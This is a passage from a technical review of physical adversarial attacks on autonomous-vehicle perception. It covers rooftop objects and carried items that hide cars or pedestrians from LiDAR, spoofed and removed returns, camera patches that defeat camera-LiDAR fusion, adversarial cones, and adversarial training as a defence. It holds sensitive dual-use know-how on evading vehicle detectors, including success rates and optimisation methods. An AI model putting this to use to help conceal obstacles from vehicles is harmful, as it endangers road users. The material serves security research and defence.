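The simulated return lies at t · r. Moving a triangle back 5 cm along its normal moves the return back by 5 cm if the triangle faces the sensor directly, and by 10 cm if it is tilted by 60 degrees. The attack uses these rates of change to backpropagate the detector's gradient to the mesh vertices, much as a renderer is used to backpropagate it to the paint. A smoothness penalty keeps each vertex close to the centre of its neighbours, because a spiky mesh would be hard to make.

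The detector itself can still block the gradient. PIXOR, an early bird's-eye-view detector for LiDAR, divides space into cells and records only whether each cell contains a point, so moving a point slightly usually leaves the detector's input unchanged. For such detectors, Tu and colleagues use a genetic algorithm. It keeps the best of 16 candidate meshes, makes new ones by mixing pairs of old ones, and randomly changes some. On a variant of PIXOR that allows gradients, this search did about as well as a white-box attack.

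The object produces few LiDAR points. The 64-beam sensor used to record KITTI has scan lines about 0.4 degrees apart, so only about seven of them hit an object 1 m tall and 20 m away.

### Hiding the object or the car beneath it

*Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes an object designed to evade LiDAR detection. In a test with a moving car, the LiDAR software of the driving system Apollo missed a 3D-printed version in all 36 frames, while it missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18. According to *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the white-box attack hid objects 71 per cent of the time, and the black-box version succeeded much less often.

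An object of this kind is dangerous only if it is itself an obstacle. Tu and colleagues instead put the object on a car's roof and optimise it to hide the whole car. It starts as a rounded lump up to 1.4 m wide and 1 m tall. The loss is

L = −Σ IoU · log(1 − s)

Here, s is the confidence of a candidate box and IoU is its overlap with the car's true box. The sum includes every candidate whose s and IoU both exceed 0.1, because one surviving box is enough to detect the car. The same mesh has to work on thousands of cars in KITTI recordings, whereas the 2019 attack optimised its object for particular frames.

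The object hid 77 to 81 per cent of cars from the two versions of PIXOR, 58 per cent from PointPillars and 32 per cent from PointRCNN. PointRCNN proposes a box from every point, so a nearby car produces too many candidates to suppress, and the attack almost never worked close to the sensor. A car counted as hidden if no box overlapped it with a bird's-eye-view IoU above 0.7. A box shifted 0.8 m along the length of a 4.5 m car fails that test, so some of the cars counted as hidden may have been detected but in the wrong place.

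Familiar objects also hid cars from PIXOR. An unmodified canoe hid 27 per cent of them and an unmodified sofa 23 per cent. After Tu and colleagues moved the vertices of each mesh by at most 3 cm, the canoe hid 60 per cent and the sofa 69 per cent.

### What held up in 2025

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues tested rooftop objects on five LiDAR detectors under one protocol. They measured the relative fall in average precision, once for boxes seen from above and once for boxes in 3D. The table gives both, in per cent:

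| Detector | Plain sphere | Method of Tu and colleagues | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1 / 26.3 | 12.2 / 36.3 | 23.6 / 44.3 |
| PointRCNN | 10.2 / 15.3 | 15.5 / 22.4 | 26.7 / 37.3 |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5 / 21.5 | 2.3 / 7.0 | 8.6 / 30.7 |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2 / 11.2 | 13.1 / 21.5 | 15.0 / 29.8 |
| SECOND | 1.3 / 9.6 | 3.3 / 12.7 | 7.8 / 17.2 |

The basic finding that the optimised shape does more damage than a sphere held on four detectors, but on PV-RCNN the optimised shape did less. The new attack, which uses a different loss and a simpler optimiser, did more damage than the sphere on all five.

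The earlier claim that an ordinary object of the same size has little effect was less well supported. The sphere alone reduced the detectors' 3D precision by 10 to 26 per cent. When Cheng, Zhang and colleagues moved the finished objects into scenes from the CARLA simulator, the plain sphere did the most damage to PV-RCNN and SECOND. Part of the effect therefore comes from having any unfamiliar object on the roof.

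The 3D figures are higher, probably because the object disturbs the estimated height of the car. If a detector draws one box around a car 1.5 m tall and a 1 m object on top, the box overlaps the true one by only 60 per cent and counts as a miss in 3D. The estimated position of the car on the road may still be correct, which matters more for braking.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 80 per cent from 2020, which is a share of cars. PIXOR was also not among the five detectors, and Cheng, Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild the software that finds the roof. They printed one object and showed it working on a small car with a real LiDAR, but the systematic tests used recordings and simulation.

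### People carrying ordinary things

A large lump on a car's roof would attract attention. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ObjVanish*, look instead for plausible combinations of a person and the things they carry. The search works through text:

1. Combine a verb, an object and a position on the body into descriptions, such as a person holding an umbrella on the head.
2. Blend the numerical codes of these descriptions with adjustable weights.
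3. Pass the blend to a model that generates 3D shapes from text, and insert the result into a LiDAR scene.
4. Run the detector and adjust the weights to lower its confidence in the person.

For physical tests, the method approximates the generated shape with items from a pool of 13 real objects. Volunteers then walked towards a parked car with a 128-beam LiDAR. The attack succeeded in 82 to 91 per cent of cases across six detectors, and in 72 to 83 per cent when the person walked across the sensor's view. An attack counted as successful only if the detector reported no box or one with an IoU below 0.1, a much stricter test than the one for rooftop objects.

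Optimisation explains only part of the attack's success. Randomly chosen descriptions succeeded 71 per cent of the time on average, compared with 88 per cent for optimised ones. In simulation, a plain block in front of the torso was enough to hide a pedestrian in 80 per cent of cases. The attack seems to exploit a gap in what the detectors learned about people more than a subtle adversarial shape, so someone carrying a large box could be in danger even without an attacker. The point cloud still contains the returns from the person, so software that also brakes for unclassified obstacles might stop in time.

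Li, Wang and colleagues also reimplemented the attack by Tu and colleagues and report 79 per cent success against PointRCNN. Tu and colleagues had reported 32 per cent against the same detector, and in the 2025 re-examination their attack reduced the detector's 3D precision by 22 per cent. The three figures are hardly comparable because the scenes and the definitions of success differ so much.

### False and missing returns

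An attacker can also interfere with the measurement itself, by adding false returns or suppressing real ones. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, simulate both in recordings from the Waymo Open Dataset and test nine detectors. An injection succeeds if the detector reports a vehicle where the false points are, and a removal succeeds if it misses the target, both at an IoU of 0.7. The table shows five of the nine. Injection is for the setting with the most false points and a phantom fixed to one place on the road, and removal is for the widest affected sector:

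| Detector | Normal mAP | Injection success | Removal success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet (camera and LiDAR) | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| DSVT | 74.0 | 37% | 71% |
| MSF, 8 frames | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT, 32 frames | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors that do better on normal data tend to resist removal attacks better but injection attacks worse. Even so, in one of the six settings, at least 94 per cent of removals succeeded against every detector. An attacker may not need to suppress all of an object's returns, because *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) found that two LiDAR detectors rely mostly on a few regions of a car.

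Zhang, Panse and colleagues attribute the vulnerability to injection attacks to a common training method. Developers copy the points of real objects from one scene and paste them into another, which gives the network more examples but, on this explanation, also trains it to detect objects that appear suddenly. The researchers tested one detector after adding an early memory of which parts of the scene were occupied. Removal attacks became slightly harder, while injection attacks became easier in five of six settings. This result makes accumulated errors in memory a less likely cause, but a direct test of the training explanation would require training the same detector with and without pasted objects.

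Such attacks barely change ordinary benchmark scores. CenterPoint's mAP fell only from 65.7 to 65.2 in the setting where it detected 32 per cent of the phantoms as real objects. The LoGoNet result also suggests that fusion with camera data may not prevent these attacks, since the camera images were unaltered and showed no vehicle at the phantom's position.

### The case for fusion

Combining sensors should protect a vehicle because an attacker would have to fool all of them at once. Suppose an attack makes the camera miss an object in 30 per cent of cases and the LiDAR in 20 per cent. If the failures are independent, both sensors miss it in only 6 per cent.

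This arithmetic also assumes late fusion, in which the system detects objects from each sensor's data separately and then combines the results. Even then, the protection depends on the rule for combining them. Accepting any object detected by either sensor makes real objects hard to hide but fake ones easy to add, while requiring both sensors to agree has the opposite effect. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that only a few examined fusion.

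A single attack can make the camera and LiDAR fail together. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) was the first study of the security of fusion-based perception. Its attack, MSF-ADV, optimises the shape of one 3D object against both sensors. The shape determines the positions of the laser returns as well as the object's outline and shading in the camera image, so one change can work against both. Much of the method deals with getting around steps in the sensing and the LiDAR software that have no useful gradient. Cao and colleagues 3D-printed the object and recorded it with real cameras and LiDAR, and they report that the attack also transfers between fusion algorithms.

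An attacker could also try to make the camera and the LiDAR detect the same phantom object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulates matching false evidence in images and point clouds and reports 85.5 per cent success in 400 KITTI scenes. But the detector it uses, PointPillars, was designed for LiDAR points alone, so the result is weak evidence about fusion.

### When the camera alone is enough

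Most current fusion detectors don't wait for separate verdicts. They extract features from the image and the point cloud, join them, and predict boxes from the combination:

boxes = g( [F_camera ; F_LiDAR] )

Fusing camera and LiDAR features inside a network can be risky because an attack on one sensor can outweigh the data from the other. Suppose the confidence for a car is 0.3c + 0.7l, where c and l are one camera feature and one LiDAR feature, both normally equal to 1. If c were a detection score between 0 and 1, an attack on the camera could lower the confidence only to 0.7. But features inside a network often have no such limits. If a patch drives c to −2, the confidence falls to 0.1, even though the LiDAR feature is unchanged and has the larger weight.

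Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, tested this with patches that only the camera could pick up. They first searched for the parts of the image where each detector is sensitive. The search may change any pixel but pays a penalty for doing so:

L = L_attack + λ · L_mask

The first term is small when the detector's confidence scores are close to zero, and the second grows with the strength of the changes across the image. Strong changes therefore remain only where they help the attack. These places were mostly on the objects for four fusion detectors, but were spread over the whole scene for the two versions of BEVFusion.

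The second stage optimises a real patch, either on the road or on the target object. The table gives the mAP for all objects without and with the road patch, and the confidence for the target without and with the object patch:

| Detector | Patch on the road | Patch on the object |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.758 / 0.759 | 0.655 / 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 / 0.808 | 0.658 / 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 / 0.862 | 0.894 / 0.189 |
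| PointAugmenting | 0.724 / 0.716 | 0.734 / 0.177 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 / 0.553 | 0.714 / 0.219 |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 / 0.353 | 0.712 / 0.168 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 / 0.514 | 0.955 / 0.095 |

The object patch reduced detection confidence for the target by an average of 79 per cent across the fusion detectors, compared with 90 per cent for the camera-only BEVFormer. LiDAR therefore gave the target little protection. The patch did not affect detection of other objects in the scene. Whether the vehicle misses the target entirely depends on the confidence threshold its software uses.

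Where the road patch works, it is more alarming because it affects detection of objects it doesn't touch. It cut BEVFusion-PKU's average precision for pedestrians from 0.990 to 0.242. Both versions of BEVFusion join camera and LiDAR features on a shared bird's-eye-view grid, which may let a disturbance on the road spread to nearby objects, but two models are too few to establish this. The attack also assumes a stationary victim vehicle, and Cheng, Choi and colleagues optimised each patch for a single scene.

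For their physical test, they posed volunteers where pedestrians had stood in 30 nuScenes frames, photographed the scene with and without a printed patch, and combined the photographs with the original LiDAR point clouds. The patch lowered the average confidence for the pedestrians from 0.672 to 0.217. This is reasonable evidence that the patch still works when printed and photographed, even without new LiDAR data, since a flat print would hardly have changed the laser returns.

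### One cone, two sensors and a memory

A detector that also uses earlier frames may retain evidence of an object even when the current frame is misleading. AdvMTO, the attack by Cui and colleagues, accounts for this. It optimises a traffic cone to hide itself, and both sensors' views of the cone, past and present, come from the same set of 15,819 flat discs:

1. Fix the cone at one place in the world and calculate its position relative to the car's sensors at each moment.
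2. Render the discs into the front camera's images.
3. Render the cone's depth from the LiDAR's position and sample it along the sensor's scan lines.
4. Remove the points that the cone or the scene would hide, and do the same for every earlier LiDAR sweep the detector uses.
5. Run the detector and adjust the cone's colours to lower its confidence.

Step 3 needs a correction because a renderer measures depth straight ahead, while a laser measures distance along the ray. A point 6.5 m ahead on a ray 30° to the side is 6.5 / cos 30°, or about 7.5 m, from the sensor.

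The colours change by gradient. For the two fusion detectors, the attack also chooses among 12 ways of pushing part of the surface in or out by up to 10 cm. The table gives the average confidence for the cone:

| Detector | Normal cone | Colours changed | Shape changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | 0.543 | 0.028 | 0.338 | 0.017 |
| BEVFusion | 0.443 | 0.368 | 0.243 | 0.180 |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.793 | 0.103 | – | – |

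Random colours that changed the image about as much did not lower the confidence, so an unusual paint job alone doesn't explain the result.

Cui and colleagues then gave each fusion detector the adversarial cone through one sensor and the normal cone through the other. With DeepInteraction, the adversarial camera input alone pushed the confidence below 0.3 in all 181 test placements, while the adversarial LiDAR input alone did so in 51. With BEVFusion, the camera input alone did so in 44 of 180 placements, the LiDAR input alone in 116, and both together in 148. An attacker therefore doesn't always have to fool both sensors, but has to know which one the detector relies on.

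The camera had surprisingly little effect on BEVFusion, given that a camera patch reduced the same detector's confidence by 69 per cent in tests by Cheng, Choi and colleagues. Their patch was made for one target object, whereas the cone had to work across many scenes with restricted colours.

**Past sweeps.** BEVFusion combines the current LiDAR sweep with nine earlier ones, and the lasers hit different parts of the cone as the car moves. The attack succeeded in 82 per cent of placements when the software generated each sweep separately, but in 59 per cent when it simply copied the current points into the earlier sweeps. Copying the points also lowered the confidence for the normal cone from 0.443 to 0.395, so a simplified simulation can distort the results for both cones.

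**Memory.** BEVFormer updates a stored bird's-eye-view grid h with each new set of images x:

h₁ = Φ(h₀, x₁), h₂ = Φ(h₁, x₂), and so on

The same cone appears in many of these images. AdvMTO passes the gradient back through all the memory updates, so the optimisation can find colours that also corrupt the memory. Compared with an attack that ignored the gradient through memory, this lowered the confidence from 0.125 to 0.103, but succeeded in only three more of the 181 placements. Changing the contents of the memory had a larger effect: with the current image unchanged, replacing the normal cone with the adversarial one in the earlier images lowered the confidence from 0.239 to 0.103.

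AdvMTO also outperformed MSF-ADV on all three detectors, but the comparison used an adapted version of MSF-ADV with one fixed-texture mesh for all scenes, whereas the original optimises an object for each scene.

The results cover a narrow case. Cui and colleagues inserted the cones digitally into nuScenes recordings, 6.5 m in front of the car, and kept only the 40 per cent of placements where all three detectors found the normal cone. They had white-box access and optimised a separate cone for each detector. They haven't yet built a cone and recorded it with real sensors. With a cone optimised for several viewing angles and placed 10 m away, BEVFormer's confidence recovered to about 0.6.

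## What survives printing, distance and an unknown model

Cui and colleagues inserted their cones into recordings digitally, so the detectors received the exact colours produced by the optimisation. A printed pattern degrades at every step between the file and the network. If the attacker also has to guess which network the vehicle runs, the attack usually loses most of its remaining effect.

### From the file to the network's input

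A printer replaces colours it can't produce with the nearest ones it can, and coloured light on a print adds a further mismatch. Jiang and colleagues tested their switchable patch on three 2D traffic-sign detectors. The patch met all its goals in 72 to 86 per cent of cases in digital images, but in only 37 to 49 per cent with a real print and a flashlight. They suspect that the colour of the light didn't match the simulation.

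Gloss can also weaken a pattern. The rendering formula given earlier for car textures multiplies the paint's colour by the brightness of the light, which describes a matte surface. Shiny paint also reflects the sky or a lamp, which adds roughly the same brightness to the light and dark parts of a pattern. Suppose the dark parts return 10 per cent of the light and the bright parts 80 per cent. The contrast (the difference divided by the sum) is 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. Glare that adds 50 percentage points to both lowers it to 0.7 / 1.9, or 0.37. On a curved panel, the glare covers only some of the pattern and shifts as the camera moves.

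Viewpoint and distance then determine how many pixels the pattern gets. A flat patch turned away from the camera by an angle θ shrinks in width by a factor of cos θ, so at 60 degrees it appears half as wide. Distance usually costs more. Take a patch 0.6 m wide and 0.5 m high, which is a ninth of the rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high. The camera has a focal length of 720 pixels and produces images of 1242 by 375 pixels, which the software shrinks to 640 by 192, a common input size for Monodepth2:

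| Distance | Patch in the camera image | Patch after resizing | Width of print in one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 m | 62 × 51 pixels | 32 × 26 pixels | 1.9 cm |
| 14 m | 31 × 26 pixels | 16 × 13 pixels | 3.8 cm |
| 35 m | 12 × 10 pixels | 6 × 5 pixels | 9.4 cm |

At 35 m the patch covers about 30 pixels of the network's input, down from more than 800 at 7 m, and any detail much narrower than 9 cm blends into its surroundings. A texture covering the car's whole rear is three times the patch's width and height, so at 35 m it appears as large as the patch does at just under 12 m. This gives full coverage an advantage even when the camera is directly behind the car.

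Motion blur also degrades a distant patch more. If the camera turns at 20 degrees per second and the shutter stays open for 10 milliseconds, every point smears across 2.5 pixels, whatever its distance. That is 4 per cent of the patch's width at 7 m and 20 per cent at 35 m. The camera's image compression alone does little to stop an attack. The patch by Cheng and colleagues still caused more than 5 m of error after JPEG compression.

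### The same patch from 7 to 35 m

Cheng and colleagues tested their patch on Monodepth2 in digital scenes, placing the patched car 7 to 35 m ahead of the camera and up to 1 m to either side. The depth error was largest at close range and stayed above 3 m throughout. Optimising the patch with EoT increased its effect by 40.63 per cent. The test covers changes in the patch's size and position in the image, but not printing, gloss or motion.

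According to Cheng and colleagues, these distances correspond to braking distances at about 40 to 90 km/h. An error of 3 m is 43 per cent of the distance at the near end of the range, 7 m, but less than 9 per cent at the far end, 35 m, where the estimate would still place the car ahead roughly where it was. Jiang and colleagues count an attack on depth as successful only if the error is at least 14 per cent, which is 4.9 m at 35 m.

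They also measured success on a real car, with the patch on the rear of a BMW and coloured light to activate it. They filmed 200 frames at distances of 3 to 15 m. The table gives success rates for the closest and farthest parts of that range. MiDaS is an older depth model trained on a mixture of datasets:

| Network | "Nearer", closest | "Nearer", 9–15 m | "Farther", closest | "Farther", 9–15 m |
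|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 66.7% | 52.5% | 45.8% | 35.4% |
| ManyDepth | 70.8% | 60.4% | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| MiDaS | 69.3% | 31.3% | 43.7% | 27.1% |

In simulation, the patch reached its two goals on Monodepth2 in 85 and 97 per cent of cases. Success rates on the real car were lower everywhere and fell with distance. The "farther" goal, which is more dangerous for a vehicle following behind, was reached less often than the "nearer" goal throughout. The field test by Cheng and colleagues showed that a permanent patch, which doesn't have to stay harmless when a light is off, can do much better.

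### One fixed patch from many viewpoints

A single success rate hides where an attack works and where it fails. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, map this for patches against image classifiers and 2D object detectors. They did not test a depth network, but the effects of size and viewing angle should be similar. The method has four steps:

1. Photograph a real scene from many positions and build a 3D model of it with Gaussian splatting.
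2. Optimise a patch for one of the views.
3. Fix the patch to the object's surface in the 3D model.
4. Render the scene from other positions and record where the patch still works.

The result is a set of viewing conditions θ, which include the camera's position, direction and zoom:

E = { θ : the attack succeeds under θ }

To check the method, Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects, among them a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. They then rendered the same views. They also tried the usual shortcut, which warps the flat patch to fit each view and pastes it into the image. These are the success rates against one classifier:

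| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 0–15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1–3 m | 0–15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | 0–15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
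| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |

At close range and steep angles, the digitally pasted patch worked in 60 per cent of views, while the real print almost never worked. In views from nearly straight ahead, the pasted patch's success rate was 11 to 16 percentage points lower than the print's. Many digital results on depth patches also come from pasted patterns, so they could overestimate or underestimate the effect of a real print.

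Yuan and Zhang report 99.30 per cent agreement between AdvScene and the photographs, but that figure compares overall averages, where errors in opposite directions cancel. In individual rows, agreement ranges from 82.5 to 99.8 per cent. It is lowest beyond 3 m, where AdvScene overestimates the attack and the pasted patch is more accurate. Yuan and Zhang therefore draw their main conclusions from near and medium distances. They leave changes in lighting, motion blur and print defects for later work.

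The larger tests used 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, each rendered from 2,457 views. The patches worked best near the view used for the optimisation and became less effective as the camera moved, turned or zoomed out. Rolling the camera mattered least, because it hardly changes the patch's size or shape. In the driving scenes the effect faded faster and less evenly, since a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. Larger patches did better but still failed at long distances and steep angles.

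EoT made the biggest difference here too. Without it, a patch had almost no effect away from its original view. Random changes in perspective, rotation and scale provided most of the benefit, while blur, noise and compression alone provided almost none. The penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns made little difference, but a renderer can display any colour, so this test can't show how much those penalties help a printed patch.

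### Light and gloss on a painted car

*R-PGA* models the interaction of light and paint for textures that cover a vehicle. Its victims are also 2D detectors. Like *BiTAA*, it represents the car as a cloud of Gaussian blobs, but each blob also stores the paint's own colour, its roughness, how metallic it is and which way the surface faces. The renderer then adds up the light arriving from every direction ω:

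light towards the camera = Σ L(ω) · f(ω) · cos(angle between ω and n)

L(ω) is the brightness of the light arriving from direction ω, f(ω) describes how strongly the surface reflects that light towards the camera, and n is the direction the surface faces. The attack changes only the paint's colour, which is part of f, so the software can render one texture under many kinds of light. An ordinary Gaussian model mixes colour and lighting, so the optimisation could give the same spot a different colour for each viewpoint, which no real paint can do.

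The second addition targets the views in which a pattern optimised with EoT still fails. *R-PGA* keeps a difficulty score s for each combination of angle, distance and light. After each use of a combination, it updates the score with the latest loss and then draws the next combination with probability P:

sᵢ ← 0.5 · sᵢ + 0.5 · Lᵢ

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

A combination whose score is higher by 1 comes up 2.7 times as often. In simulation, the complete method reduced the average precision of six detectors from 0.613 to 0.068. Precision fell only to 0.126 without the model of light and material, and to 0.097 without the difficulty scores, so the model of light and material contributed more.

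For the physical test, the researchers put printed textures on a 1:24 scale car and took about 1,200 photographs of each under strong, normal and low light. *R-PGA* reduced YOLOv3's average precision from about 0.91 to 0.30 in strong light, 0.18 in normal light and 0.36 in low light. An earlier texture, GCAC, was nearly as effective in normal light, reducing it to 0.23, but average precision was 0.64 in strong light and 0.82 in low light. Testing in only one kind of light can therefore make a texture look far more reliable than it is.

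Even with better modelling, the attack was weaker on a physical object. *R-PGA* left YOLOv3 with 4 per cent of its normal precision in simulation and 31 per cent on the model car, although the two tests also used different viewpoints. No comparable test has shown how well the method works against depth networks, whose errors may not follow the same pattern.

### When the attacker doesn't know the network

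Jiang and colleagues also tested patches made for one depth network on three others. Each cell gives the success rates for the patch's two goals in simulation:

| Patch made for | Monodepth2 | ManyDepth | MiDaS | Depth Anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 96.7 / 85.4% | 43.5 / 18.7% | 0 / 25.3% | 12.5 / 6.2% |
| ManyDepth | 43.6 / 11.4% | 80.0 / 93.7% | 0 / 12.1% | 18.7 / 10.9% |
| MiDaS | 11.7 / 7.5% | 12.1 / 0% | 82.6 / 59.9% | 25.6 / 5.2% |
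| Depth Anything | 2.5 / 23.3% | 8.3 / 20.0% | 5.6 / 16.3% | 72.0 / 84.0% |

Patches succeeded in an average of 82 per cent of cases on the network they were made for, but only 14 per cent on the other networks. Jiang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the difference between convolutional networks, such as Monodepth2 and ManyDepth, and transformers, such as MiDaS and Depth Anything. But patches transferred little better between the two transformers than between the two groups. Only Monodepth2 and ManyDepth, which are closely related, showed much shared vulnerability. The road patterns of Liu, Wu and colleagues transferred even less.

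The table also shows that Depth Anything is vulnerable to an attacker with full access. Few studies have attacked later depth models. Kusakabe and colleagues fooled Depth Anything V2 with projected light, but their search relied on that network's own output. There is therefore little evidence that a printed pattern can fool a recent depth model unknown to the attacker. In 2D detection, *R-PGA* tested a texture made for YOLOv3 on two large models. The texture reduced average precision only from 0.90 to 0.74 on DINO and from 0.94 to 0.67 on GLIP.

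Tests with ordinary changes to a scene offer some indirect evidence. In *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025) rendered 13,693 variations of 38 scenes and tested nine depth models on them, including Depth Anything V2, UniDepthV2 and Depth Pro. The models did well with new lighting and with moved or rotated objects. They did worse when something partly hid the object or when its material changed, for instance from wood to metal. Rotating the camera or changing its focal length was among the hardest tests. When an object's material changed, Depth Anything V2's accuracy varied less than that of MiDaS, with an instability score of 0.24 compared with 0.40.

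None of these changes was adversarial, and the scoring ignores errors in an object's overall distance, which matter most to an attacker. Before scoring an object, Nugent and colleagues rescale and shift its predicted depths to fit the true ones as well as possible, so the benchmark measures only whether the object keeps its shape in the depth map. A network that placed a whole chair at twice its true distance would show no error.

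### From a wrong estimate to a crash

Driving software doesn't act on each frame separately. A tracker combines measurements over time, often with a Kalman filter, which in its simplest form updates an object's estimated distance like this:

new estimate = old estimate + K · (measurement − old estimate)

Suppose K is 0.3 and the true distance stays constant. A 10 m error in one frame shifts the estimate by 3 m, and 1.5 m of that remains after two correct frames. If the error persists, the estimate is wrong by 8.3 m after five frames and by 9.7 m after ten. An attack that works only in scattered frames may therefore have little effect, while one that works for a second can also move the car's position in the tracker.

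Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on 2D detection of stop signs in single frames affect driving. They printed full-size signs with three published attacks, filmed them from a driver's position at 4 to 45 m and measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance. They then reproduced those detection rates in a driving simulator with a Kalman tracker, the planner from Apollo and a braking controller from another driving system. The most effective attack had a success rate of 71.2 per cent at the detector, but no attack made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds from 40 to 56 km/h.

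The reason is the distance at which the attacks worked. At 48 km/h the car needs about 15 m to stop. Under one attack, YOLOv3 detected the sign in only 38 per cent of frames at 20 to 25 m, but in 90 per cent at 15 to 20 m. The tracker had therefore registered the sign before the car had to brake.

The 71.2 per cent figure is misleading because it averages the share of missed frames over nine distance ranges, and the target detector, YOLOv2, never found even the normal sign beyond 20 m. By the same calculation, the normal sign would have an attack "success rate" of 66.4 per cent. Yuan and Zhang avoid this problem in their detector tests by subtracting the failures that occur without a patch.

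These results do not show that such attacks are harmless. When Wang and colleagues optimised the attack to account for the vehicle's braking distance and how large the sign appears as the vehicle approaches, the rate of stop-sign violations rose by about 70 percentage points. Their simulator dropped detections at random in each frame. If misses are independent, a detector that misses an object in 70 per cent of frames has a 3 per cent chance of missing it ten frames in a row, and one that misses it in 95 per cent of frames has a 60 per cent chance. Real misses tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike, so the simulation may underestimate how long an object goes undetected.

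The stop-sign results also cast doubt on an argument by Cheng and colleagues. They expect the growing error at close range to keep the following car moving until it crashes, but if its tracker had located the car ahead at 35 m, it may already have started to brake. The failures in their field test did persist, however. The detector found the patched car in 66 frames during 256 seconds of driving, or about once every four seconds, and few trackers could maintain a reliable track from so few detections. But the following car was already close behind, so the test does not show what would happen during an approach from farther away.

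In *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues review 121 papers on attacks and defences and trace how an error passes through a driving system. They rate depth patches as causing large errors, but with only medium precision and persistence from frame to frame. They also find that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or localisation against systems that combine sensors. Software details can matter just as much. Apollo, for example, smooths the paths of tracked objects and may predict no movement for a slow or parked one, which blocks some attacks that work on a simpler chain of networks.

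Tracking can also make a brief error worse. Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second in a nuScenes recording. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and deleted the car's history, so the prediction software temporarily had no forecast for the car. The researchers changed the label directly in the software and did not build an attack that would cause the mistake.

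Two closed-loop tests come closer to depth estimation. Zhao, Huai and colleagues used a textured car, and Zheng, Hu and colleagues used roadside objects. Both attacks led to collisions in simulation, so the perception errors lasted long enough to change how the attacked vehicle drove. But the first test used depth from two cameras and the second used a multi-camera detector, so neither measures how often an attack on a monocular depth network would cause a crash.

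## Training models to resist attack

A tracker can smooth over some of a depth network's errors, but the network keeps making them. Adversarial training tries to prevent them by attacking the network while it learns. The developer looks for weights θ that do well even against the worst pattern an attacker could choose:

choose θ to minimise E[ max L( D_θ(x + δ), d ) ], with the maximum over δ in Δ

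Here x is a training image, d is its correct depth map, δ is the attacker's change and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it by running an attack on the image for a few steps against the current weights. It then updates the weights to reduce the error on the attacked image, and repeats. The network therefore learns to resist the patterns this attack finds, but a stronger attack may find patterns that cause larger errors.

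The formula needs the correct depth d, which is missing when a network learns from plain video or stereo pairs. The simplest substitute is the network's own prediction for the clean image, but this also passes on its mistakes. If the network predicts 12 m for a car that is 10 m away, the training teaches it to predict 12 m under attack as well.

Choosing Δ is also difficult. Much adversarial training uses projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that can change every pixel slightly, within a norm bound. A printed patch leaves most of the image unchanged but can turn a black pixel white. A norm bound loose enough to allow that change would let the attacker replace the whole image.

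### A photograph of a car on a board

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, present a training method that needs no depth labels. Several of them had earlier designed the car patch disguised as dirt. Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, extended the work with more attacks, objects and networks. Each training step works like this:

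1. Cut the rear of a car out of a photograph and treat it as a flat board with the car's real width and height.
2. Place the board in a KITTI street scene, at a random distance of 5 to 10 m and a random angle of up to 30 degrees to either side. Calculate where it appears in both images of a stereo pair.
3. In one of the two images, optimise a change to the board that makes the car look farther away. The change may affect at most a tenth of the pixels.
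4. Run the depth network on the attacked image.
5. Use the predicted depth to rebuild that image from the other, unattacked one.
6. Compare the result with the image as it was before the attack, and adjust the weights to reduce the difference.

The last two steps reuse the reconstruction loss from ordinary self-supervised training. KITTI's stereo cameras are 0.54 m apart. With a focal length of 720 pixels, a board 7 m away shifts by 720 × 0.54 / 7, or about 56 pixels, between the two images. If the attack doubles the predicted depth to 14 m, the software looks for the car's colours only 28 pixels away and copies the wrong part of the scene. To lower the loss, the network has to predict the right depth despite the pattern.

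The board's position in the two images thus supplies its true distance during training, so no label is needed. That position has to be accurate. When Cheng and colleagues placed the board in the second image as if the cameras were only 0.27 m apart, the trained network blurred the car's outline.

Step 3 limits the number of changed pixels. Like the hard border of a patch mask, this count has no useful gradient, so the method replaces it with a smooth cost for each pixel:

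cost = ½ · [ tanh(b / γ) + 1 ]

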